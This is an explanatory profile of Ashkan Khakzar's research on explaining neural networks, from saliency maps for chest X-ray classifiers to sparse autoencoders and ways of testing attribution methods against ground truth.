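# Ashkan Khakzar on what attribution maps and learned features can show about neural networks

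## What has Khakzar worked on, and how did the work move from images to language models?

Ashkan Khakzar is a machine-learning researcher who studies how to explain the behaviour of neural networks. A neural network turns an input (an X-ray, a sentence) into an output (a diagnosis, the next word) by passing numbers through layers of simple connected units called neurons. It learns the strengths of these connections from examples. The people who build a network know all the strengths but can't tell from them why a particular X-ray led to a particular diagnosis. Researchers have devised many methods for explaining such outputs, but the explanations often disagree. In his work, nearly all of it joint, Khakzar keeps returning to the question of how anyone can know that an explanation of a network is true. He began with medical images in Munich, then moved to models that combine images and text,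 and then to language models.

### Basic terms

The word "feature" has two meanings in this field. An input feature is a part of the input, such as a pixel, an image patch or a word. A learned feature is a pattern inside the network that responds to a concept, such as a group of neurons that becomes active when a photograph contains a car.

Feature attribution scores each input feature by how much it contributed to one output. If a network labels a chest X-ray "pneumonia", an attribution method scores every pixel, and a heat map of those scores drawn over the X-ray is called a saliency map. Many methods compute the scores by removing input features and recording how the output changes. The network still needs a complete image, so the removed pixels are replaced with another value, such as black, called the baseline.

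Suppose the pneumonia network relies on a faint mark that one hospital's scanner leaves in the corner of its images. A saliency map that highlights the lungs would be plausible, meaning that it makes sense to a human observer, but it would not be faithful, because it does not reflect what the network used. The faithful map would highlight the corner, and it would look absurd. Telling whether a map is faithful or only plausible takes ground truth, meaning independent knowledge of what the network uses. An experimenter would have a good part of that knowledge after stamping the mark onto the training images and making sure that nothing else in them indicated the diagnosis.

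Learned features are harder to identify than pixels because they mostly don't correspond to single neurons. Davies and Khakzar (2024), in *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability*, compare the idea that they do to the "gnostic cell" of neuroscience, a hypothetical brain cell that would fire only at the sight of one's grandmother. Many neurons in artificial networks are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated concepts. The usual explanation is the superposition hypothesis, which holds that a network represents more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept a direction in the space of all the neurons' activations. A space with many dimensions has room for a vast number of directions that are almost at right angles to each other. Because the angles are not exact, the concepts interfere with each other somewhat, but the network can still function as long as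 only a few of them are active at once.

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small second network that tries to undo this mixing. It takes the activations **x** that one layer produces, a list of *n* numbers. Its encoder turns them into a much longer list of *m* numbers, one for each learned feature in a large dictionary, and training pushes most of these to zero, which is the "sparse" part. Its decoder then tries to rebuild **x** from the few that remain. In the form given in *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* (2025), training minimises the average of

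‖**x** − dec(enc(**x**))‖² + λ‖enc(**x**)‖₁

The first term is the reconstruction loss, the squared distance between the original activations and the rebuilt ones. The second is the sum of the active learned features' strengths, weighted by λ. Together, they train the autoencoder to reconstruct each activation accurately from few features. Gemma-2-2B, a small Google language model, passes lists of 2,304 numbers from layer to layer. The autoencoders that Lan, Torr and colleagues (2024) used for the Gemma models in *Quantifying Feature Space Universality Across Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders* had 16,384 learned features each.

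The features an autoencoder learns do not come with names, so a person or another language model has to look at the inputs that activate a feature most strongly and guess what they have in common. Davies and Khakzar describe the best-known case, in which Templeton and colleagues found a feature that was active for mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge in many languages and for pictures of it. When the researchers strengthened this feature, the model brought the bridge into its answers to many queries where it normally would not. Changing something inside a network and observing how the output changes is called a causal intervention. It tests the guessed name in a way that looking at examples cannot, but nobody knows what share of the millions of features in that study have such a clear meaning.

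### Munich: saliency maps and chest X-rays

Khakzar earned a doctorate at the Technical University of Munich under Nassir Navab. Khakzar selected six first-author papers from 2019 to 2022 for the Munich group's website, and three of them appeared at a medical-imaging conference. The medical work also gave Khakzar a reason to study how to explain neural networks. In the doctoral thesis, *Rethinking Feature Attribution for Neural Network Explanation* (2023), Khakzar describes rebuilding a pneumonia classifier that performed about as well as radiologists and finding that the input features it relied on often did not coincide with the disease. The accuracy score could not show whether these features were traces of the scanner, traces of how a hospital stored its files, or real biological signs that clinicians had overlooked.

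Khakzar wrote the thesis's framing chapters alone. Its five papers are joint work, and Khakzar is first author of three and equal first author of two. All five start from the problem that different attribution methods highlight different parts of the same image for the same prediction, and that the tests meant to rank the methods also conflict. In one paper, Khakzar and co-authors look for the sparse routes through the network that matter for a given input. In another, they try to identify the input features that carry the information the prediction needs. A third, *Do Explanations Explain?* (2022), of which Khakzar, Pedram Khorsandi and Rozhin Nobahari were equal first authors, uses the network itself to generate inputs on which attribution methods can be checked. Khakzar also rejects the habit of accepting a saliency map because it looks right.

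The paper that most anticipates the later work is *Towards Semantic Interpretation of Thoracic Disease and COVID-19 Diagnosis Models* (Khakzar, Musatian and colleagues, 2021), a study of chest X-rays with Khakzar as first of eight authors. The team objected that a saliency map marks a region without showing what the network recognised there, and looked for units inside the network that matched named pathologies. A unit here is one "feature map" of an image network, a grid of neurons that all apply the same filter at different places in the image.

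Their method, Network Dissection, came from earlier work on ordinary photographs. For each unit, the researchers set a threshold that only the strongest 0.5 per cent of its activations exceed. They scaled the grid of activations up to the size of the X-ray and kept the area above the threshold. They then compared that area with boxes and outlines that mark pathologies and parts of the lung in two public datasets. The score is the area of overlap divided by the total area the two cover, summed over all images that contain the concept. A unit that scored at least 0.04 for a concept counted as a detector of it.

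The main comparison concerned rare diseases. Few images in CheXpert, the large X-ray collection on which the team trained its classifiers, show pneumonia, so a network is penalized little for neglecting it. A weighted loss penalizes errors on the rare positive cases more heavily. The network trained with the weighted loss had 100 concept detectors, compared with 65 in the one trained without it. Pneumonia detectors became much more numerous, and detectors of consolidation (lung tissue filled with fluid) tripled. Yet the weighted network was no better at classification, as measured by AUC and F1. The two networks had therefore learned different features despite having the same test scores, and only inspecting them internally revealed this. *Analyzing the Effects of Handling Data Imbalance on Learned Features* (Khakzar, Li and colleagues, 2022), a follow-up with Khakzar and Yawei Li as equal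 first authors, again reported differences between models that the usual performance figures do not reflect.

The number of detectors depends on the overlap threshold, and 4 per cent is a lenient one. Khakzar and colleagues acknowledge this, so they draw conclusions only from comparisons between networks. A unit can also respond to consolidation without influencing the diagnosis, so the researchers used what they called semantic attribution to score each unit's contribution to a single prediction. They applied Integrated Gradients to the internal units instead of the pixels. This attribution method adds up the output's sensitivity along a path from a baseline to the actual value. In the severe COVID-19 cases that they display, the unit that contributed most to the predicted severity was a consolidation detector. These are only a handful of examples, but the procedure combines the two halves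 of Khakzar's later work, finding learned features and then measuring how much each one contributed.

### Oxford: the 2024 essay

After Munich, Khakzar joined Philip Torr's group at the University of Oxford as a postdoctoral researcher. Khakzar described the work there as pursuing the same goal with vision-language models, which take images and text together. In September 2024, Khakzar won a Google grant for research on Gemma Scope, a public set of sparse autoencoders for the Gemma 2 models.

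The essay by Adam Davies and Khakzar explains the change of method through a comparison with the history of psychology. Behaviourism, dominant in the 1950s, held that stimulus and response were enough to explain human conduct, without reference to mental states. It failed to account for language learning and working memory, among other things, and the "cognitive revolution" of the 1960s put mental representations and information processing at the centre of psychology. Davies and Khakzar see feature attribution as the behaviourist stage of network explanation, since it relates an input to an output. It suited a period when most networks were classifiers trained for a single task. Large language models learn from enormous amounts of text before anyone gives them a task, and researchers now also want to know what these models have learned.

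Davies and Khakzar divide the newer research into semantic and algorithmic interpretation. Semantic interpretation studies a network's representations, to find which concepts they encode and how those concepts affect what the network does. Its methods include sparse autoencoders and probes. Probes are small classifiers that try to predict a property, such as a word's part of speech, from a network's activations. Algorithmic interpretation studies a network's operations, usually by looking for circuits, which are parts of the network that together carry out a step of a computation. Their example is the induction circuit, which continues a pattern from earlier in the text, such as by completing "Vernon Dursley and Petunia Durs" with "ley".

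They call the old and new approaches "complementary rather than competing". A doctor who asks why a patient's scan received a particular diagnosis is asking about one output, and a catalogue of everything the network represents would not explain it. The methods also share techniques. Class Activation Mapping, a popular way of making saliency maps, computes them from activations inside the network. The comparison with behaviourism is therefore a loose one, since a strict behaviourist would not look inside at all, whereas many attribution methods depend on the network's internal activations or gradients. The comparison does hold for what these methods explain, which is the link from input to output.

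Studying a network's internals does not by itself show whether an explanation is true, either. Davies and Khakzar warn of the Rashomon effect, in which several explanations fit the same behaviour equally well. If erasing concept A from a network changes its output exactly as erasing concept B does, the experiment cannot show which concept was responsible.

Parts of this scheme go back to the thesis, where Khakzar compared network explanation with psychology and neuroscience. For instance, removing neurons from a network to see which ability suffers resembles studying patients with damage to one region of the brain. Khakzar also borrowed three kinds of analysis from computational neuroscience: mechanistic (how neurons come to behave as they do), interpretive (why a system has the structure it has), and descriptive (what the neurons respond to). The thesis classes both attribution and the decoding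 of neurons as descriptive. The essay, written a year and a half later, instead divides methods by whether they explain one output or the network's representations, which puts attribution on the behaviourist side and the decoding of neurons under semantic interpretation.

### Language models and models that see

Khakzar is usually one of the middle authors on the papers about language models. The study by Lan and colleagues concerns universality, the hypothesis that different models come to represent similar concepts in similar ways. If it held, a steering vector (a direction added to a model's activations to change its behaviour) might transfer from one model to another. The contribution statement credits Khakzar with advice only, so the findings are evidence on a question that interests Khakzar but can hardly be taken as Khakzar's own position.

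Venhoff, Khakzar and colleagues (2025), in *How Visual Representations Map to Language Feature Space in Multimodal LLMs*, used sparse autoencoders to study how a language model processes images. Khakzar was second of five authors. The team connected an image network to Gemma-2-2B by training a single linear layer between them, leaving both networks unchanged. Autoencoders trained on the language model's text activations therefore still described it, and the team could use them to track an image's representation through the layers. In the early layers, the autoencoders reconstructed the image's activations poorly. Around layer 18 of 26, the reconstruction error settled, and the names of the most active learned features began to match what the picture showed, as judged by GPT-4o. Most commercial vision-language models also train the language model, so the exact layer may not carry over to them.

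*Too Late to Recall* (Venhoff, Khakzar and colleagues, 2025), by the same five authors, found a practical drawback of this late translation. Khakzar was again second author and credited with feedback and work on the manuscript. The researchers asked 14 vision-language models factual questions about things shown in pictures, and counted only the cases in which the model had recognised the thing. Eleven of the 14 answered less accurately from pictures than they, or the language models they were built on, did when the question named the thing in words. LLaVA-1.5-7B, for example, fell from 30 to 19 per cent. Language models look up facts about a name largely in their early layers, and in the weaker vision-language models the picture had not yet become a recognisable "name" by then. To test this explanation, the researchers copied early-layer activations from the text-only model into three of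 the weaker models, on questions that these had got wrong. This recovered 35 per cent of the lost accuracy on average, compared with 16 per cent when they copied the same activations to random positions. The result is causal evidence for the explanation, although roughly two thirds of the gap remained.

Khakzar returned to attribution in *RelP* (2025), by Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues, as third of four authors. The most direct way to learn what a component of a language model contributes is activation patching. This means running the model on two sentences that differ in one respect, copying the component's activation from one run into the other, and measuring the change in the output. Doing this for every component of a large model is slow. Attribution patching is faster because it estimates all the effects at once from gradients, but the estimates are often bad. Rezaei Jafari and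 colleagues replaced the gradients with coefficients from Layer-wise Relevance Propagation, an attribution method published in 2015 for image classifiers, and checked the estimates against activation patching on 100 pairs of sentences about who gave what to whom. For the MLP layers of GPT-2 Large, which process each word position separately, the correlation with the measured effects rose from 0.006 to 0.956. The gains were smaller for attention, the component that moves information between words. The saliency maps from Khakzar's Munich years had mostly lacked a measured effect to compare them with.

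*Too Late to Recall* gives Khakzar's affiliations in December 2025 as Oxford and MATS, an AI safety research programme. The Torr Vision Group has since moved Khakzar to its list of former members, without naming a new employer.

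## Why is an explanation that looks right not yet evidence?

Khakzar argues against accepting explanations just because they look sensible, starting from the fact that attribution methods disagree. When two methods give different maps for the same network, image and prediction, the maps can't both be complete accounts of what the network used. In *Do Explanations Explain?*, Khakzar, Khorsandi and colleagues (2022) also consider a milder reading, in which the maps are all correct and show different aspects of the problem.

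Two attribution methods can disagree about the same input without either being wrong. Suppose a network's pneumonia score depends on the brightness *x* of one patch, from 0 to 1, as min(2*x*, 1), so the score reaches its maximum at half brightness and then stays flat. At *x* = 0.9 the gradient is zero, because a small change in brightness would not change the score. Replacing the patch with a black baseline would lower the score from 1 to 0. A method based on the gradient therefore rates the patch as irrelevant, while one based on replacement rates it as decisive. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a taxonomy of attribution methods, traces the common failures to mismatches between what a method measures and what its user wants to know.

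That doesn't help a user who has only a heat map and doesn't know which question it answers. Khakzar complains in the thesis that the field was largely unaware of the disagreement and kept drawing conclusions about models from whichever maps it had.

People accepted the early methods because the maps made sense to them. Researchers later turned this impression into scores. One score measures how far the highlighted area overlaps with a box that a person has drawn around the object. Another, the "pointing game", checks whether the map's highest value falls inside the box. Both scores measure agreement with the person who drew the box, but the network may not use what a person would use. The thesis cites work in which networks classified ordinary photographs using only patterns unlike anything people go by.

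Checking maps against human-drawn boxes can fail in both directions. For the pneumonia network that relies on a scanner's mark, a faithful map would miss the radiologist's box and score badly, while a method that outlines the lungs in every X-ray, regardless of the network, would score well. Human boxes would be a tolerable substitute for ground truth if networks rarely relied on something unexpected. But Khakzar's pneumonia classifier often relied on input features that did not coincide with the disease, which suggests that the boxes are not a tolerable substitute in medical imaging.

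### Maps that recover the picture

Some popular methods really do produce sensible maps almost regardless of the network. The best-known is Guided Backpropagation, a variant of the plain gradient map. To compute a gradient, a program starts from the output score and works back through the layers:

**r**ₗ₋₁ = Wₗ Mₗ **r**ₗ

Here **r**ₗ lists how strongly each neuron in layer *l* would push the class score up or down, Wₗ holds the connection strengths, and Mₗ blocks the neurons that were inactive for this input. Guided Backpropagation's only change is to set the negative numbers in **r**ₗ to zero before each step back, which discards the neurons that would push the score down. The resulting maps are much less noisy than plain gradients and show crisp outlines of objects.

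Zheng, Sang and Xu (2025), in *Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective*, use a network with one hidden layer and random weights to explain where the outlines come from. Each neuron's weights form an arrow in the space of possible images, and the neuron is active only if its arrow points to the same side as the input image. The map is a sum of the active neurons' arrows, each multiplied by that neuron's entry in **r**. Once the negative multipliers are removed, every remaining arrow in the sum points to the image's side. With enough neurons, their sideways components cancel out, and the sum points in the direction of the image. Zheng and colleagues prove that the map then approximately equals the input, up to scale, so even a network that has learned nothing can produce a recognisable picture of a cat.

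In *When Explanations Lie*, Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2019) found a related failure in rules that pass only positive contributions back through a deep network, including one version of Layer-wise Relevance Propagation (LRP). Each step back multiplies the scores by a matrix with no negative entries. Repeated multiplication narrows the range of directions the scores can take, until almost any starting scores lead to the same direction. The last layer, which separates "cat" from "dog", can then do little more than rescale the map. In one of their examples, the maps for "Persian cat" and "King Charles Spaniel" were almost identical. Of the methods with modified rules that they tested, only DeepLIFT avoided this failure. It lets positive and negative contributions influence each other, and when Sixt and colleagues removed that interaction, DeepLIFT failed in the same way.

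*Rethinking Positive Aggregation and Propagation of Gradients in Gradient-based Saliency Methods* (Khakzar, Baselizadeh and Navab, 2020) tested two ways of favouring positive gradients. One passes only positive values back through the layers, as Guided Backpropagation does, and the other keeps only positive gradients when adding them up into a map. With either, the maps showed conspicuous parts of the image but were insensitive to the class they were supposed to explain.

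*Do Explanations Explain?* acknowledges that similar maps for two classes do not prove a failure, because a network might use the same part of a photograph for both. But the maps also changed little when the researchers replaced the network's weights with random ones, which ruins its predictions. A map that stays nearly the same when the network no longer makes a prediction probably does not explain that prediction.

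Zheng and colleagues offer a partial defence of these maps, which they propose reading as the input information that takes part in the decision, not as scores of importance. They point out that the methods do well in tests that cover up the highlighted pixels. They also review criticisms of the random-weights test, including that randomising a network from the last layer downwards tends to preserve the scale of its activations, so large activations still contribute strongly. This defence may justify using the maps to show what passes through the network, but it doesn't help a doctor who wants to know why the network chose pneumonia over another disease if the map for the other disease looks the same.

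The thesis applies the point to chest X-rays. In *Learning Interpretable Features via Adversarially Robust Optimization*, Khakzar, Albarqouni and Navab (2019) trained X-ray classifiers to withstand adversarial examples, which are inputs with small changes chosen to mislead a network. They hoped the classifiers would then rely on input features more relevant to the diseases. Khakzar later reports that the regions highlighted by the gradient maps did not agree with the class activation maps. The gradient shows only how sensitive the output is to small changes in each pixel, but a clinician who sees a pleasing map over the lungs may conclude that the network based its diagnosis on them.

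A map that highlights the lungs is evidence that the network used them only if the map would be less likely to appear when the network used something else. The lungs are among the most conspicuous structures in a chest X-ray, so a method that recovers conspicuous structures will highlight them whether or not the network used them. A map from such a method should therefore barely change a clinician's opinion of the network.

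### A pruned network with the right output

A more demanding check is to cut a network down to the part that supposedly matters and see whether it still gives the same output. Khakzar, Baselizadeh and four coauthors showed in *Neural Response Interpretation through the Lens of Critical Pathways* (2021) that an explanation can pass this check and still be wrong.

Wang and colleagues had earlier searched for the "critical pathway" of an input, a small set of neurons that reproduces the network's output for that input. In VGG-16, a standard image classifier, they could discard about 87 per cent of the neurons and still get the same prediction. The remaining neurons seemed to be the ones the network had relied on.

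Khakzar and colleagues objected that pruning can activate neurons that were inactive. In these networks, a neuron adds up its inputs and outputs zero if the total is negative. Suppose neuron C receives +3 from neuron A and −5 from neuron B. The total is −2, so C outputs zero. If the pruning algorithm deletes B, C receives only the +3 and becomes active. The pruned network can then reach the original output with the help of C, which contributed nothing to it before (if an output of zero counts as no contribution).

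The researchers designed a pruning algorithm to fail. It estimates the effect of removing each neuron as the size of its activation times its gradient, then repeatedly deletes the neuron with the smallest effect but spares inactive ones. They ran it on VGG-16 with 1,000 photographs from ImageNet, a large image collection, and kept 10 per cent of the neurons. About 69 per cent of those had been inactive in the original network. According to the thesis, roughly 60 per cent of a VGG network's neurons are active for a typical image, so a random selection would have contained only about 40 per cent inactive neurons.

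The 69 per cent figure shows what the pruning goal permits, not what a reasonable pruning method does. Only about 8 per cent of the neurons kept by Wang and colleagues' method were inactive when it used its usual starting values, though random starting values moved its pathways much further from the originally active neurons. Khakzar and colleagues recommend choosing neurons by their estimated contribution to the output instead. The formulas for that approach give inactive neurons a contribution of zero, so their absence from its pathways is not an empirical finding.

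The researchers therefore looked for other evidence by generating images to maximize each pathway's response. For a photograph of figs, the contribution-based pathways produced images of figs, whereas most of the pruned pathways produced something like noise. But the researchers judged these images by eye, which is the kind of check the thesis warns against. The paper's removal tests on input features are stronger evidence.

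### What visual checks are good for

Khakzar accepts some uses of visual checks. A map can suggest a hypothesis that an experimenter can then test, for example that the network is reading the corner of the X-ray. The pointing game can expose a method that highlights the same place for every class. Among methods that have already passed objective tests, a sharper map is more useful than a blurred one, since a blurred map may cover much of the healthy tissue around the diseased area as well.

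The thesis also defends attribution against a common criticism. Several researchers have added noise to an image, too faint for a person to notice, and completely changed the saliency map without changing the prediction. They concluded that the noise had "fooled" the attribution method. Khakzar replies that the noise is a new input feature that the network may now be using, in which case a faithful map would have to change. The argument about human boxes applies here too, because the criticism assumes that whatever looks unchanged to people is unchanged for the network.

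The reply shows only that such a map may be right. The critical-pathways paper notes that gradients can change drastically around a single input, so a gradient map might change even if the network still relies on the same parts of the image. Only a test of what the network uses can show whether its reliance has changed too.

### Names for learned features

An observer names a learned feature by guessing from the inputs that activate it most strongly, and that name can look right but be wrong. The name "Golden Gate Bridge" is persuasive because, as Davies and Khakzar note, the feature also responds weakly to other famous bridges and other San Francisco landmarks. But this is one vivid example from a study whose autoencoders had up to 34 million learned features.

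Nobody can inspect millions of learned features by hand, so researchers have language models propose names for them and then have language models grade those names. Davies and Khakzar accept that automated names agree reasonably well with human judgement, but warn that errors can compound when one model grades another's work, especially if both are the same type as the model under study. Agreement with human judgement also measures plausibility, just as agreement with a box drawn by a human does for a saliency map.

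Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) tested this worry in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, using the random-weights check from research on saliency maps. Transformers are the type of network behind most language models. The researchers trained sparse autoencoders on the Pythia models (70 million to 6.9 billion parameters) and on copies of those models with random weights. They sampled 100 learned features from each autoencoder and had a Llama model write a description of each. They then gave the same Llama model passages with certain words marked, and it judged from the description whether those were the words that activated the feature.

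In the largest model, the scores for the trained and random versions overlapped at every layer the researchers examined. This was not simply because the test was too easy, since the scores fell almost to chance when the researchers fed the trained model random noise in place of each word's usual representation.

The descriptions of the random networks' features were often accurate. Many of these features responded to only one or a few words, and a random network can preserve the differences between words without having learned anything about them. A good score therefore shows that a description predicts when a feature is active, but not that the network learned the concept in training. Heap and colleagues did find a difference when they measured how widely each feature's activity spread across different words. The spread grew in later layers of the trained networks, which suggests more abstract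 concepts, but not in those of the random networks.

This last result also favours autoencoders, and Heap and colleagues say they do not claim that autoencoders learn nothing from trained models. They cite an earlier study by Bricken and colleagues, in which automated scores did separate trained from random single-layer transformers, and one by Karvonen and colleagues, in which autoencoders extracted much more meaningful structure from trained chess-playing models than from random ones. Heap and colleagues also saw relatively low scores for random versions of their smallest models, but the gap between trained and random models narrowed as the models grew. They suspect that chess differs because useful concepts in chess, unlike those in language, need not be rare.

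In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) left the language model intact and randomised parts of the autoencoder. They also built artificial activations from 3,200 known directions, some active far more often than others, so that they could count how many an autoencoder found. All four autoencoder designs they tested accounted for about 71 per cent of the variation in these activations, but three recovered only 7 to 9 per cent of the directions, nearly all of them the most frequently active. The fourth recovered 43 per cent.

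On Gemma-2-2B, where nobody knows the true directions, a partly random autoencoder scored 0.87 for the quality of its automated descriptions, and a fully trained one scored 0.90. But the partly random autoencoder still had a lot of room to learn. Its directions had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their random starting points, which lets each one turn by up to 37 degrees in a space of 2,304 dimensions. Versions with completely fixed random parts did worse. In one comparison, they accounted for about 60 per cent of the variation in the activations, against 85 per cent for the trained autoencoder. When Korznikov and colleagues randomly fixed the part that determines which inputs activate a feature, only about 30 per cent of the features had descriptions that scored above 0.7. Training therefore improves the scores, but a high score alone can't show that an autoencoder has found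 the concepts a model uses. The researchers present their results as criticism of the tests, not of autoencoders as such, and propose that any new design should have to beat the partly random versions by a clear margin.

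## How can an explanation be tested against what the network really uses?

The most direct way to test an explanation is to remove the input features it marks as important and see whether the output changes. In a deletion test, the experimenter blanks out an image's pixels in order of their attribution, highest first, and records how fast the class score falls. If the score falls no faster than it does when pixels are removed in random order, the saliency map does not identify the pixels the network relies on. An insertion test starts with a blank image and adds the highest-ranked pixels first. Both tests treat importance as the effect of removal, which is ambiguous.

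### Ears, whiskers and the Shapley value

Khakzar gives the example of a network that can recognise a Persian cat from either its ears or its whiskers. Suppose the score is 1 if at least one is visible and 0 otherwise. When both are visible, covering either one leaves the score at 1. A test that removes one feature at a time therefore gives both a contribution of zero, although the network must be using at least one of them.

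The Shapley value, which comes from cooperative game theory, avoids this result by considering every combination of features. If the input features are added one at a time to an empty image, a feature's Shapley value is the amount it raises the score, averaged over every possible order. The ears raise the score by 1 if they are added before the whiskers and by 0 if they are added after, so their value is 1/2. The whiskers also get 1/2.

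Two of the axioms behind the Shapley value lead to the same answer. Efficiency requires the contributions to add up to the full image's score minus the empty image's score, which is 1. Symmetry requires equal contributions for input features that have the same effect in every combination. The thesis appeals instead to the null-feature axiom, which gives zero to any input feature that never affects the output. That axiom isn't enough here, because it also allows zero for an input feature that does have an effect. The Shapley value is the only solution that satisfies these three axioms and linearity.

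Khakzar nevertheless denies that Shapley values settle the attribution problem. One reason is that the values depend on how the image is divided up. Suppose the ears are two pixels, both of which the network needs to see, and the whiskers are one pixel. If we treat the ears and whiskers as two groups, each gets 1/2. If we treat the three pixels separately, the whisker pixel gets 2/3, because it raises the score in four of the six possible orders, and each ear pixel gets 1/6. The ears' total drops from 1/2 to 1/3, and the axioms give no reason to prefer either division.

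The values also depend on the baseline, which replaces the removed parts of the input. Black is a common choice, but painting a black object black does not remove it. Khakzar prefers replacements that fit the rest of the image, such as sky in place of a flying bird. *ExplainerPFN* (2026) describes this choice of replacement values for tables of data. Drawing values without regard to the other entries shows how the model responds to any input, but it produces combinations that never occur in practice. Values that fit the other entries avoid this problem, but they have to be estimated, which introduces errors.

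Computing exact Shapley values for *N* input features takes 2ᴺ runs of the network, or about 10³⁰ for an image cut into 100 patches. Practical methods approximate the values instead. These approximations can violate the axioms that justify using Shapley values, so they need testing like any other method.

The baseline is also a problem for the deletion test. A photograph with blacked-out patches may be unlike anything the network saw in training, so the network's score may fall because the image is strange and not because the missing pixels mattered. To avoid this, some researchers train a new network on images without the highlighted pixels. If the new network is still accurate, the map missed something predictive. But the new network may have learned to use input features that the original ignored, so its accuracy is only indirect evidence about the original.

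### Patches with a known effect

In *Do Explanations Explain?*, Khakzar and colleagues tried to avoid these problems by making input features whose effect they knew. They started with an image of random noise and a network trained on ImageNet. They kept the network's weights fixed and adjusted the pixels in a small patch of the image until the patch had the effect they wanted on the output.

In the null-feature test, one patch raises the score for class A. The researchers optimise another patch to raise the score for class B while keeping this penalty small:

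(Φ(both) − Φ(A patch))² + (Φ(B patch) − Φ(noise))²

Φ is the score for class A with the named patches present. A small penalty means the B patch barely changes this score, whether or not the A patch is there. A faithful map for class A should therefore leave the B patch blank.

Two tests of class sensitivity follow the same plan. In one, the image contains a patch for each class, and the map should move from one patch to the other when the class being explained changes. In the other, the image contains a single patch that matters for only one class, and the maps for the two classes should differ. The saturation test recreates the cat example with two patches. Either patch is enough for the full score, so a method should credit both.

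The table gives the scores for six of the nine methods. Lower is better in the first three columns, and higher is better in the last.

| Method | Null feature | Two patches, two classes | One patch, two classes | Saturation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GradCAM | 0.135 | 0.176 | 0.050 | 0.243 |
| IBA | 0.211 | 0.191 | 0.295 | −0.223 |
| Extremal Perturbation | 0.047 | 0.039 | 0.759 | −0.680 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.534 | 0.344 | 0.759 | 0.212 |
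| Guided Backpropagation | 0.704 | 0.555 | 0.979 | 0.703 |
| DeepSHAP | 1.03 | 0.507 | 0.934 | 0.221 |

GradCAM, which weights the activations of a late layer by their gradients, did well on all three tests where a lower score is better. IBA, which replaces internal activations with noise and keeps those the prediction depends on, came next. DeepSHAP approximates Shapley values, yet it did worst on the null-feature test, which checks one of the Shapley axioms.

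Extremal Perturbation searches for the smallest region that preserves the output. The paper's conclusion lists it among the class-sensitive methods, but with a single patch in the image it did no better than Integrated Gradients. It also tended to highlight only one of the two patches in the saturation test. One patch is enough to preserve the output, so this is a failure only if the user wants to know everything that contributed. Guided Backpropagation had the best saturation score, but it highlighted null patches too, so it probably highlighted both patches only because it highlights nearly everything.

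The generated patches are imperfect ground truth. They may be unlike anything in the training data, as *AttributionLab* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2023, with Khakzar as seventh of eight authors) points out, and nobody knows which pixels within a patch matter.

### A network built by hand

Another approach is to train a network on artificial images whose labels depend on features the experimenter chose. If the label "red rectangle" depends only on a red rectangle, a faithful map should highlight the rectangle, but the network might recognise it by its corners alone. *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (2026) likewise separates the input features that determine the correct label from those that influence the model's prediction.

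Zhang and colleagues demonstrated the problem with a tiny dataset. Images in one class had a rectangle in the centre and a smaller one near a corner, while images in the other had circles in the centre and near the opposite corner. The trained network classified every image correctly. It was still perfect when shown only the outer objects, but with only the central objects it scored 50 per cent, no better than guessing. It had not used the central objects, which were half of the intended input features. This is an example of the Rashomon effect, in which many models can be equally accurate while using different information.

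The training set had only one image per class, so the experiment shows that this can happen but not how often. Researchers still make the assumption that the experiment challenges. *How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM* (2026) places geometric shapes on busy backgrounds and assumes that the network uses the whole shape. Because the backgrounds carry no information about the class, it is reasonable to count highlighted background as an error, but the network may still use only part of the shape.

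Zhang and colleagues therefore set the network's weights by hand as well. Their main network finds the most common colour in an image, and its basic component recognises a single whole number. To recognise 5, it first computes

A₄(*x*) = ReLU(ReLU(*x* − 4) − ReLU(*x* − 5))

A₅(*x*) = ReLU(ReLU(*x* − 5) − ReLU(*x* − 6))

ReLU turns negative numbers into zero and leaves others unchanged. For whole numbers, A₄ is 1 if *x* is greater than 4, and A₅ is 1 if *x* is greater than 5. The detector's output is ReLU(A₄ − A₅):

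| *x* | A₄ | A₅ | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 6 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Three such detectors, one each for a pixel's red, green and blue values, together recognise one exact colour. Later layers count the pixels of each colour, and the network outputs the colour with the most pixels. Every pixel of that colour therefore contributes equally to the result, every pixel of a competing colour counts against it, and the dark grey background (20, 20, 20) has no effect.

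The researchers compared each attribution map with this ground truth. Precision is the share of the map's attribution that falls on relevant pixels, and recall is how much of the relevant pixels' true contribution the map recovers. The F1 score combines the two, and a method needed at least 0.5 to pass.

Integrated Gradients failed with the usual black baseline and passed with the true background colour. The two colours look almost the same to a person, but the researchers had designed the network to respond unpredictably to any colour outside the set it was built to handle, including black. In a trained network, nobody knows which baseline is neutral, or whether one exists. DeepSHAP passed when the researchers ignored the signs of its scores but failed when they counted them. It found the relevant pixels without reliably showing whether they were evidence for or against the winning colour.

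The results for LIME, which scores whole segments of an image, depended on the program that drew the segments. LIME failed with Felzenszwalb. With Quickshift it passed at a threshold of 0.5 but would have failed at 0.6, and with SAM it passed at both. The threshold is thus partly arbitrary, but the differences between settings of the same method don't depend on it.

Zhang and colleagues also used the hand-built network to check the removal tests. They ranked eight attribution methods by their agreement with the ground truth and compared this ranking with the one from an insertion test. The rank correlation was 0.42 when unfamiliar colours had no effect on the network, and 0.02 when they triggered unpredictable responses. For a deletion test, the correlation fell from 0.61 to 0.47. With only eight methods, these correlations are imprecise. In a simpler task, where black was neutral, an adapted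 insertion test had a correlation of 0.94 with the ground truth. Removal tests can work well, but only if the replacement value is neutral, which is hard to know for a trained network.

### Does a failure on a hand-built network matter?

Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their network does not fully resemble a trained one. One of their designs has 17 layers and 675,033 parameters, comparable in scale to a small image classifier, but its weights are tidier than anyone would expect training to produce. They reply that developers usually present an attribution method as suitable for any network of a certain type, so a single failure on a network of that type is enough to refute the claim. Passing the test does not confirm the claim, because the method may still fail on another network.

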